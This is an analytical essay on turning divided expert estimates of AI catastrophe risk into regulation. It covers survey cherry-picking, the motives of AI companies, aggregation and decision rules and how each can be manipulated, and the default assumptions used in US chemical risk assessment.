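AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 14%, almost three times the median. It also adds the averages for the two bad outcomes to get 31% as respondents' credence that AI will make the world markedly worse. The same method gives 50% for AI making it better. The 14% mean describes the typical researcher poorly, because more than half of the respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than 10%.

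PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports averages inconsistently in its *List of p(doom) values*. For machine-learning researchers, the list gives the mean and adds that the medians were 5–10%. For AI safety researchers, it gives only the mean of 44 answers from 2021. The medians on that survey's two questions were 20% and 30%, about ten points below the means. People also tend to go into AI safety research because they are worried about AI.

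Lists of individuals involve much more selection. The book's website quotes eleven prominent signatories of the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The website discloses that all eleven signed, but a list drawn from signatories of a warning was bound to be alarming. The page mentions Yann LeCun only as having shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to PauseAI, LeCun considers doom from AI less likely than an asteroid strike.

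The page quotes only Hinton's estimate that the existential threat is above 50%. In the same answer, he said that he does not usually give that number because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20% was plausible once he took account of the views of everyone he knew. The second figure is more useful to a policymaker because it already allows for disagreement. TechSpot reported that he called it "just a wild guess" on another occasion.

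The estimates on such lists are also answers to different questions. Most of those below come from the book's website, and the last two come from *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026), which covered the public alarm of September 2026.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20% | Most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
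| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly spoils its future in the same period |
| Victoria Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI, if it is badly made |
| Dan Hendrycks, 2023 | Over 80% | "P(doom)", undefined |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
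| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |

Axios wrote that Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had echoed Hubinger's position for years. Of the figures it gave for the four men, only Hubinger's was for extinction within a decade, a much stronger claim than Amodei's.

PauseAI admits that definitions vary and that many people give no time horizon. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing estimates directly and marks people who build or fund AI systems. A footnote on the book's website points out that one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but probably won't. A high number is a reason to regulate only in the second case.

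### A treaty and a "broad consensus"

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting large-scale AI training, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and would monitor training above 10²². The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about four times the upper limit to train its public model R1.

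They quote one survey result carefully, reporting that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome and stating the condition attached to the question. They could have chosen a higher figure, since the shares were 41% to 51% on the three questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment.

Elsewhere they are less precise. They write that many experts see around a 10% chance of "future AI advances causing human extinction". The survey question with almost the same wording had a median answer of 5%. Their sentence is still true because it says "many", and 47% of respondents answered 10% or higher. But they then ask what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10%, as though that were the low end of opinion. Besides the survey, they cite an encyclopedia's list of individual estimates and a campaign group's page of quotations, neither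 of which is a sample of the field.

They also claim "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. They cite a single article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and others, whose agreement with one another does not show that the field agrees. The 2023 survey would have been better evidence, since 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have higher priority. After reading an argument that advanced AI will do exactly what we ask for instead of what we want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

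Experts can agree that the risk deserves attention without supporting a halt. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed and 39% something faster. On a separate question, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Scher and colleagues mention none of these results, though opinion may have shifted since 2023.

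They also argue that governments should prepare for a long pause because experts disagree about how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe. In 2024 Lofgren and Eshoo had argued the opposite, that a restrictive law lacked grounds because the field disagreed. Scher and colleagues start from a public statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely. "Broad" could mean 60% of experts or 95%. Under such a rule, a determined minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. A minority could also block regulation indefinitely if legislators waited for experts to agree on the danger, so both rules reward people who manufacture doubt.

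### When a minority view should count

If failing to regulate a real risk would be far worse than regulating unnecessarily, expert disagreement is a better reason for caution than for delay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. Some researchers therefore want to prioritize preventing unlikely disasters as well as addressing present harms.

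Suppose nine of ten experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 20%. The catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a rule that costs 0.5 units would halve its probability. On the majority's estimate, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.05 units, a tenth of its cost. If all ten experts get equal weight, the chance is 2.1% and the rule prevents an expected loss of about 1 unit, twice its cost. A legislator could rightly vote for the rule because of an opinion that nine experts reject, even if she thought it had only a 5% chance of being right.

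But she has to know that his is a minority view, because her calculation depends on how much weight she gives it. If a campaigner tells her that "experts" put the chance at 20%, the rule will seem worth 10 units. She might then accept a stricter version that does no more good and costs 9 units, over eight times what it is worth. Misquoting the experts can therefore do harm even when some regulation is justified.

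If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000 units instead, the original rule would be worth having even at the majority's 0.1%, so the case for it wouldn't depend on the tenth expert's estimate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise argues in its footnote that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI. On that view, the survey median would have supported a shutdown as well as the 48% did.

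This reasoning can also support the case against regulation. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think the current path is riskier. If one expert in ten expected worldwide monitoring of computing to end in permanent tyranny, the calculation would have to include that opinion too. With losses this large, the answer can depend on tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. It is reasonable to ask a dissenting expert for arguments that other people can check, and not just for a probability.

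Bengio gave an honest version of the argument in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca. He said that AI researchers disagree about scenarios that range from fantastically good to terrible. He concluded that public policy should invest in understanding these scenarios better and make sure that we avoid the catastrophic ones.

Comparisons with familiar dangers are less careful. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. This explains why the public was shocked, but it makes the number seem more reliable than it is. Boeing could base its estimate on tests and millions of flights, while a researcher's 10% may, as Axios notes, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Sundin objected to an earlier version of the comparison, arguing that asking researchers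 about superintelligence was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. That is a good reason to distrust researchers' estimates, but it applies equally to low and high ones.

### Whether AI companies profit from alarm

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI executives have reversed the tobacco industry's method. Tobacco companies asked for more research into a present harm, whereas AI companies talk about enormous future ones. Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making.

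Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly the timing. In early 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. That March, executives including Musk called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He infers that the companies wanted to make present harms look small and to appear to be the only ones who could control AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a milder criticism, which could be true even if every warning were sincere. The criticism is that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

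Sacks, Trump's adviser, makes a similar accusation from a very different political position. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose public warning set off the alarm in September. Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then backed Coxon. According to Axios, many people saw this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing.

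Neither Kayser-Bril nor Sacks is known to have produced an internal document showing such a plan. Critics suspect the companies of several aims, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Suspected aim | What would help confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| To burden rivals | Internal plans that favour a rule because smaller firms could not afford it | Support for rules that exempt small firms and bind the company itself |
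| To seem important | Marketing or investor plans that present danger as a sign of power | Public admissions that make the company look incompetent |
| To draw attention from present harms | Instructions to steer officials away from topics such as discrimination | Support for strict rules on those harms as well |

The companies' lobbying does not fit a single plan. SB 1047 would mainly have burdened the largest developers, because it covered only the most expensive models. OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill, saying that it preferred federal rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two split again over the Senate talks of September 2026, which OpenAI supported and Anthropic distrusted. OpenAI's record fits the suspicion better than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had warned about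 AI in general but resisted a specific law. Still, a company like Anthropic may also gain from rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

Some of the warnings also predate the AI Act, so they were not invented in 2023 to distract European politicians. Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave his range of 5 to 50% in 2011. Both could still have found a sincere belief commercially useful later.

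Defenders of the companies reply that a business interested only in profit would not ask to be regulated. The strength of this argument depends on what the company asks for. Supporting a binding law with penalties is good evidence of sincerity because the company accepts real constraints, while a company that issues a warning with voluntary promises gives up very little. Hubinger's statement is mixed evidence. A 10% chance of extinction might impress investors with the power of the technology, but he also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which makes little sense as marketing. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. If alarm is normally bad for business, AI executives may be spreading it because they believe the danger is real.

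Funding is a poor guide to who is sincere, because people use it to explain opposite views. Tegmark observes that most AI researchers, including those who work on safety, depend directly or indirectly on technology money. He says a cynic would blame this for their denial of superintelligence, but he thinks there are more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of imagining exponential change. Kayser-Bril, by contrast, sees the industry's interests behind alarm about AI.

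### Comparing the two sides

The documentary evidence about motive is stronger against people who delay regulation, but it comes from other industries, as with ExxonMobil's internal climate research. No comparable document has surfaced showing that an AI company privately dismisses the danger it warns about, or that an opponent of AI regulation privately accepts the danger they deny. Within the AI debate, the evidence of undeclared interests is somewhat stronger against people who urge caution about new laws, because Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 article left company ties unlisted, but this is much weaker evidence than ExxonMobil's documents.

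Both sides have clearly cherry-picked. NetChoice and Casado did so when arguing against new rules, as did Tegmark and Harris when warning of the danger. Cherry-picking by advocates of regulation is easier to prove because they quote numbers that anyone can compare with a published survey. A vague statement that the science is "in its infancy" is harder to check, but that does not make it more honest.

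There is little evidence that selective quotation by either side has changed a law. Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

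## Ways to turn divided opinion into a decision

To act on divided expert opinion, a regulator needs a fixed method for turning many answers into one number (an *aggregation rule*) and a decision rule that links that number to an action. Interested parties can exploit the choice of either rule. Some aggregation rules are much harder to exploit than others, but they achieve this by ignoring part of what the experts said.

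### Combining the answers

The simplest aggregation rules use only the experts' probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. These rules give very different results for the legislator's panel of ten, whose answers ranged from 0.01% to 80%.

| Rule | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n* | 16.0% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest answers and take the mean of the rest (here *k* = 1) | 9.95% |
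| Median | Take the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two | 4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Turn each answer into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), and find *O* = (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*). The result is *O*/(1 + *O*) | 2.9% |

The safety rule she is voting on is worth its cost if the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%, and only the mean is above that threshold.

The best rule depends partly on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on an online forum, defends the mean for cases where one expert is right and nobody knows which. But suppose two experts both started at 50%, and each then found separate evidence that brought them down to 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event. The combined evidence is nine to one against, which gives a probability of 10%. This is lower than either expert's answer, and therefore lower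 than any average of them.

Readers of the essay replied that medians and the geometric mean of odds had been more accurate than means on real forecasting questions. That record is a good reason to use them for similar questions, but nobody can collect one for human extinction.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe its use in fields from volcanology to public health. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas:

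1. Each expert estimates *N* quantities from her field whose true values the analysts know and she does not. She gives a low, a middle and a high value for each (her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles). These mark out four intervals, which should contain the true value with probabilities *q* of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. Her calibration score *C* is the chance that a perfectly accurate expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. If *s* is the share of true values that fell in an interval, the analysts add up *s* × ln(*s*/*q*) over the four intervals, multiply by 2*N*, and look up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
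3. Her information score *I* rewards narrow ranges. It is the sum of *q* × ln(*q*/*r*), averaged over the questions, where *r* is the share of the plausible range that an interval covers.
4. Her weight is proportional to *C* × *I*, or zero if *C* is below a cut-off. The analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose an expert answers ten test questions. If one true value falls in each outer interval and four in each inner one, her calibration score is 0.83. If three fall in each outer interval, six of the ten lie outside ranges she was 90% sure of, and her score is 0.0018, about 460 times lower. Information scores usually differ only by a factor of about three, so she can't make up for this by giving narrower ranges.

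Many experts make inaccurate judgments despite their credentials. In 33 studies with 322 experts, Colson and Cooke found only 87 with a calibration score above 0.05. Reputation is a poor substitute for testing, because experts' rankings of one another reflected experience and publications but not performance. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the nine experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. A combined forecast that gave weight to only two of them scored 0.928, compared with 0.044 when all nine counted equally, although the analysts scored it on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

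One expert received all the weight in 15 of the 33 studies. If that happened on the legislator's panel, the official estimate could be anything from 0.01% to 80%, depending on who did best in the test. Whoever writes the test questions therefore has a lot of influence, and critics have long complained that the weights are sensitive to the choice of questions.

Related questions make this worse. An expert who misjudges a cause they share will get them all wrong, and the score counts each miss as separate evidence against her. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of accurate experts rejected up to 68%. Questions about AI would probably be related in this way, since an expert who underestimates the speed of progress will miss on every benchmark.

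It is also unclear what test would identify people who can predict an AI catastrophe. Colson and Cooke say that the ideal subject for expert judgement is measurable in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. They also note that there may be no experts at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour, as an AI catastrophe would. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about extinction, so weighting their forecasts by that accuracy would have given an essentially arbitrary answer.

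### How far one person can move the result

An interested party can leave experts out or persuade one to answer dishonestly.

| Change to the panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 9.95% | 2.9% | 4% |
| Leave out the expert who said 80% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Leave out the two lowest answers | 19.9% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| The expert who said 0.01% now says 99% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 7.5% |

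Only the median stays on the same side of the 10% threshold throughout. A campaigner could push the median above 10% only by excluding the four least worried experts or getting two of them to give falsely high answers.

Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the *breakdown point*, the share of answers someone must corrupt to move a result without limit. According to the textbook chapter *Robust estimators*, it is zero for the mean, because one extreme answer is enough however large the sample, and about half for the median. For a trimmed mean, it is roughly the share of answers dropped at each end.

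The breakdown point matters most for quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of a disaster in dollars. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so one expert in ten can move the mean by at most ten percentage points. Odds have no such limit, so one expert who claims to be nearly certain can greatly change the geometric mean of odds. If the least worried expert said one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000, the geometric mean would fall from 2.9% to 1.2%, while the ordinary mean would hardly change. If that expert said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other nine thought.

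People can manipulate a trimmed mean even though it discards the extreme answers. Bankers did so for years with Libor, an interest rate calculated daily from a panel of banks' estimates of what they would each have to pay to borrow. The calculation dropped the top and bottom quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. In 2012 a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting of Libor and its European equivalent, Euribor.

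Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, explain why dropping extreme answers did not prevent this. On 29 June 2012 seven banks reported rates for Australian dollars, and the calculation left out the highest and the lowest. If the lowest bank had reported the same rate as the highest, its answer would still have been left out. But the next-lowest answer, 3.99%, would have dropped out and an answer of 4.03% would have come in, raising the average by 0.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could gain or lose €68 million from a change of one basis point in Libor or Euribor. The same happens on the legislator's panel when the expert who said 0.01% switches to 99%. The trimmed mean leaves out the 99% but now includes the 80%, so it doubles.

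A single bank had much more influence on a small panel. It could move the Australian dollar rate, which had a panel of seven banks, by 1.13 basis points on average, but Euribor, which had 43, by only 0.17. Three banks acting together had roughly three times as much effect as one. Using the median would have reduced the effect by about a third. Eisl and colleagues also found that honest answers varied so much that nobody could reliably detect manipulation from the answers alone, and investigators relied on emails and phone calls. They wanted banks to report their actual transactions so that others could check the banks' answers.

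*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) gives a theoretical defence of trimming. When experts give yes-or-no reports and some of them lie, a truncated mean minimises the worst-case error (measured as an absolute difference), as long as the share of liars stays below a limit. The proof assumes that the honest experts start from the same beliefs and have equally good information, which is untrue of people who disagree about AI.

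### What the median ignores

The median protects the legislator from a dishonest minority, but it also keeps an honest minority from influencing the result. If the four most worried experts on her panel became certain of a catastrophe, the median would still be 4%. The mean would rise to 41%, and at that probability the safety rule would prevent an expected loss of about four times its cost. The median would also stay at 4% if the four least worried experts proved that their part of the risk was zero.

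Two examples from readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* show how hard it is to know which minorities deserve attention. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which is far too high, and the median of one in 100 million is much more accurate. In the second, people estimate their chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason that any given sequence is rare and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are identical in both cases, so no aggregation rule that uses only the estimates can get both right.

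The median has a good record for ordinary forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. When the possible loss is enormous, a legislator can still use the median but lower her threshold for action. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.1%, far below the panel's median. She needs to examine the minority's reasons most carefully when the median is just below the threshold and the mean is above it.

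### Three rules for deciding

Once she has a probability, the usual method is to choose the option with the lower expected loss. That loss is 100*p* without the safety rule and 1 + 90*p* with it, which gives the 10% threshold.

A policymaker who doesn't trust any single probability can use the whole range of estimates instead. Under the *worst-case rule* (economists call it maximin), she compares the largest loss each option could bring. Under *minimax regret*, she compares each option's largest possible regret. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss she could have had if she had known the true probability.

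| Decision rule | Adopt the safety rule when | Verdict on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The combined estimate is above 10% | Yes with the mean, no with the median |
| Worst case | The highest estimate is above 10% | Yes, since the largest loss is 73 units with the rule and 80 without |
| Minimax regret | The highest and lowest estimates add up to more than 20% | Yes, since the largest regret is 1 unit with the rule and 7 without |

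The worst-case and regret rules avoid arguments about averages, but they give great power to whoever invites the experts. When the lowest estimate is near zero, minimax regret requires adopting the safety rule if the highest estimate exceeds about 20%. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and a campaigner brings in a tenth who says 21%. At the mean estimate of 2.2%, the safety rule would cost more than four times its expected savings, yet minimax regret would still require adopting it. Inviting more people who say 0.1% would not change that result.

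An opponent of regulation can do the same with cost estimates. If one expert on the original panel says the safety rule would cost 9 units instead of 1, both methods reject it, even if everyone else thinks that estimate is wrong.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, found further difficulties in a large class of problems where data can never fully reveal which policy is better. The worst-case rule can make it optimal to ignore all the data. When the data reveal little, minimax regret can leave infinitely many equally good decision rules, all of which sometimes pick a policy at random.

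The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret because it keeps a decision reasonably close to the best one, whatever the truth is. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) shows that it usually leads to splitting a population between two policies. The share that should get policy B is *M*(B)/(*M*(A) + *M*(B)), where *M*(A) is the largest amount by which A could outperform B, and *M*(B) is the largest amount by which B could outperform A. For the panel, the formula would apply the safety rule to 7/(7 + 1), or about 88%, of AI developers. Dropping the expert who said 80% would lower the share to 75%, and also dropping the one who said 40% would lower it to 50%. One extreme expert would therefore change how many developers the rule covers, but would not determine the whole outcome.

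Splitting also lets the regulator compare the two groups and adjust the shares later, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. He suggests it for tuberculosis clinics, where one patient's treatment has little effect on another's recovery. It is poorly suited to preventing AI catastrophes, because a disaster at one unregulated company could harm everybody, but it could work for testing or reporting duties whose costs and benefits are uncertain.

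### When waiting is rational

All three methods assume that the legislator has to decide now. Waiting may be better if she is likely to learn something that would change her decision. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is either 2% or 30%, and she thinks these equally likely. The average is 16%, so adopting the safety rule now prevents 1.6 units of expected loss at a cost of 1, a net gain of 0.6. If she could learn the answer from a study first, she would adopt the rule only in the 30% case, when it gains 2 units. Her average gain would then be 1 unit, which is 0.4 more than from adopting the rule now.

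This calculation is correct only if nothing bad can happen while she waits. If more than about 27% of the danger falls within the waiting period, acting immediately is better even if the study is certain to give an answer. If a tenth of the danger falls within that period, waiting is worthwhile only if the study has at least a 39% chance of giving an answer. Economic models of climate policy have the same structure. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

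Both regulating and failing to regulate can be irreversible mistakes. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) considers both the money that nobody can recover once a regulation is in force and the lasting environmental damage that the regulation avoids. A legislature risks little by trying a reporting duty that it can repeal the next year, but a law that drives an industry abroad may be as hard to undo as some of the harms it was meant to prevent.

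Evidence may not arrive by itself, though people who recommend delay often assume it will. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, notes that a company which only waits learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation, while a small pilot teaches it something at limited cost. It adds that waiting is a real option only if the possible loss is limited and there is a genuine decision to make later. In AI policy, the evidence may depend on the rule that opponents want to postpone, as it did with the tests that SB 1047 would have required. In the example above, if waiting produces no evidence and a tenth of the danger passes in the meantime, the legislator gains 0.44 units instead of 0.6.

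Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by scaling it up. Scaling up is risky in their model because it is irreversible. They show that if a company underestimates the harm to others, its regulator does best to cap how much the technology can grow in each period, setting the cap as evidence comes in. This adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee over everything the company might privately learn or want.

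The two economists think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because later systems caused no significant harm and taught us a lot. But this judgement relies on the outcome, which nobody knew in 2023, and a decision to continue can be a bad bet even if it turns out well.

A waiting period also needs an end, because an opponent of regulation can always ask for one more study. The legislator could set that end by a date or by an acceptable level of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) says that both kinds of rule, when used to pace AI, fix one outcome and leave another uncertain. A date prevents endless delay but may come before the evidence is available.

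### Features that limit selection

These weaknesses suggest five features to look for in the rules on chemicals, tobacco and climate pollution. None of the five requires a regulator to judge anyone's motives.

1. The regulator fixes the panel, the questions, the aggregation rule and the threshold before anybody knows the answers. Otherwise a lobbyist can wait for the results and then discover good reasons for preferring the median, or for excluding the person who said 80%. Interested parties will fight over the method instead, but without knowing which choice will favour them they have less to gain.
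2. The regulator publishes the full expert distribution, with the experts' reasons and interests. Anyone can then see what an advocate has left out, and a minority whose view the median ignores still gets a hearing. Publication also makes it easier to say that the experts disagree too much for anybody to act, so it works best alongside a rule that says what happens when they disagree.
3. A *default assumption* states what the regulator will assume while the science is unsettled, and what evidence would justify a departure. With a default in place, creating doubt no longer produces delay automatically. It does favour one side, and a standard for departure that nobody can meet would turn a provisional assumption into a permanent one.
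4. Where possible, legal duties depend on a *trigger*, an observable fact such as a test result or the amount of computing power used to train a model. Eisl and colleagues wanted records of real transactions for a similar reason, since a bank can shade its opinion more easily than its accounts. A trigger can still be a poor measure of danger, as Newsom said of the threshold in SB 1047, and companies may design products to stay just below it.
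5. A body with the power to enforce the rule reviews whether the regulator has followed it. A regulator under pressure may otherwise abandon its own method as soon as the result is inconvenient. It helps if the regulator has no reason to want to. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee in their model, only the adaptive speed limit always remains worth following through. Review can also cause delay, because a company that dislikes a rule can challenge each step of it in court.

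## Chemicals: default assumptions and the burden of proof

US regulators have relied on default assumptions about chemicals for decades. These defaults have let agencies set limits while scientists still disagreed about how dangerous a chemical was, but they have not prevented long delays in assessing chemicals. Since 2025, the government has been changing some of the defaults.

### Different answers from the same data

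By the 1970s, federal authorities had a settled method of finding safe doses for most poisons, but they treated carcinogens as unsafe at any dose, as Rodricks (2019) recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*. As laboratories learned to detect chemicals at a few parts per billion, carcinogens turned up in more and more places. Banning them all became impractical, so agencies began to estimate how large each risk was. The agencies drew very different estimates from the same studies, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on this history. Companies and public interest groups both sued.

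A laboratory can usually afford only about a hundred animals, so it gives them very high doses, hoping to see a clear effect. In tests of the sweetener saccharin, rats received the equivalent of 800 diet drinks a day, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Saccharin Risks* (1977). Someone then has to estimate the effects at the doses people actually consume, but several mathematical curves may fit the animal data equally well.

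*The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 1983 National Research Council report, gives three estimates of the dose of diethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Three models produced estimates of 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the chemical appeared 90 times as dangerous under the first model as under the third. The method of converting a rat's dose into a human one could change the estimate by a further factor of up to 35. Together, the choice of model and conversion method could change the estimated risk by a factor of 3,000.

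Bigger experiments hardly help, because even the largest on record, which used 24,000 mice, could only measure the dose that gives tumours to an extra 1% of animals. Regulators often worry about risks of 1 in 100,000. People also interpret the experiment's results differently. Reason's *Sweet Truth* (1984), an opinion piece on saccharin, presented the bladder tumours as compatible with a safe threshold, but analysts who plotted the same data on a finer scale had found that tumours increased with dose even at the lowest doses.

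Each agency also had its own policy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed treating a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk from drug residues in meat as insignificant. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted to use such risk estimates only to set priorities. Lawyers for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had argued in pesticide cases for principles that implied a total ban on any carcinogen, although the agency adopted a more flexible approach in 1976.

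An agency with so much freedom could choose cautious assumptions for the chemicals it wanted to regulate and less cautious ones for the rest. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because scientists could defend either choice.

### The Red Book

Congress asked for a study of the problem, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The committee behind it included academics, a chemical company employee and a representative of the car workers' union.

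The committee distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates the harm a chemical does, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. A chemical's economic importance is relevant to risk management but should not influence risk assessment. The committee thought assessment would still involve some policy choices. It counted 25 points in identifying a hazard, and another 13 in relating harm to dose, where an assessor may have to choose between plausible assumptions without a scientific answer.

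It therefore called for agencies to make these choices once, for all chemicals, and to publish them. *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, another chapter, calls each preferred choice a "default option". An agency that departs from its published default has to explain why, which makes it harder to pick assumptions selectively. But manufacturers still have a reason to oppose a cautious default, because it will usually count against them whichever chemical is assessed next.

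In its *Recommendations*, the committee also asked for written assessments that separate scientific findings from policy judgements. Independent scientists would review these assessments before any major regulation or major decision not to regulate. Nobody could review a chemical in which they or their employer had a substantial interest. The agency could reject the reviewers' advice but would have to answer serious criticism. The committee advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation because it had found no clear evidence that this reduced political influence and expected it to obstruct communication.

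It was harder to decide how much evidence should displace a default. OSHA's 1980 rules counted benign tumours as a sign of cancer risk. The agency would consider arguments to the contrary only if a company had at least two good lifetime experiments in each of two mammal species, with every tumour of a type or at a stage known to be benign. An interagency group asked only for "definitive evidence", which it did not define. OSHA's version left much less to argue about, but it could have excluded good science that came in an unexpected form. OSHA had not used these rules in a published assessment by the time of the Red Book.

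### How to calculate a safe dose

For harms other than cancer, EPA normally assumes that there is a threshold dose below which the body can tolerate a chemical. EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) explains how the agency estimates a dose that is probably safe for a lifetime. The agency takes the highest dose at which an experiment found no harm and divides it by an *uncertainty factor* for each gap in the evidence.

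| Gap in the evidence | Usual factor |
|---|---|
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| The data come from animals | 10 |
| The experiment was too short to show lifetime effects | 10 |
| Even the lowest harmful dose is known only from a study that found no safe one | 10 |

If rats in a long-term study show no harm at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the first two factors apply, and the reference dose is 5/(10 × 10) = 0.05 mg per kilogram a day, or 3.5 mg a day for a 70 kg person. If the study had lasted only 90 days, the third factor would reduce the reference dose to 0.005 mg per kilogram a day.

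Under this rule, missing data lower the reference dose instead of postponing the decision. A manufacturer who thinks 0.005 mg is too strict has a reason to pay for a long-term study, because a favorable result could raise the dose tenfold. EPA cites this incentive as an argument for adding an uncertainty factor when the data are incomplete. Good evidence from sensitive humans can reduce the total factor to 1, as it did for fluoride's effect on teeth.

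EPA still uses this method. Its *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023) describes uncertainty factors as a way to account for data gaps. The agency used a combined factor of 3,000 for lifetime exposure to GenX chemicals, which manufacturers use to make non-stick coatings.

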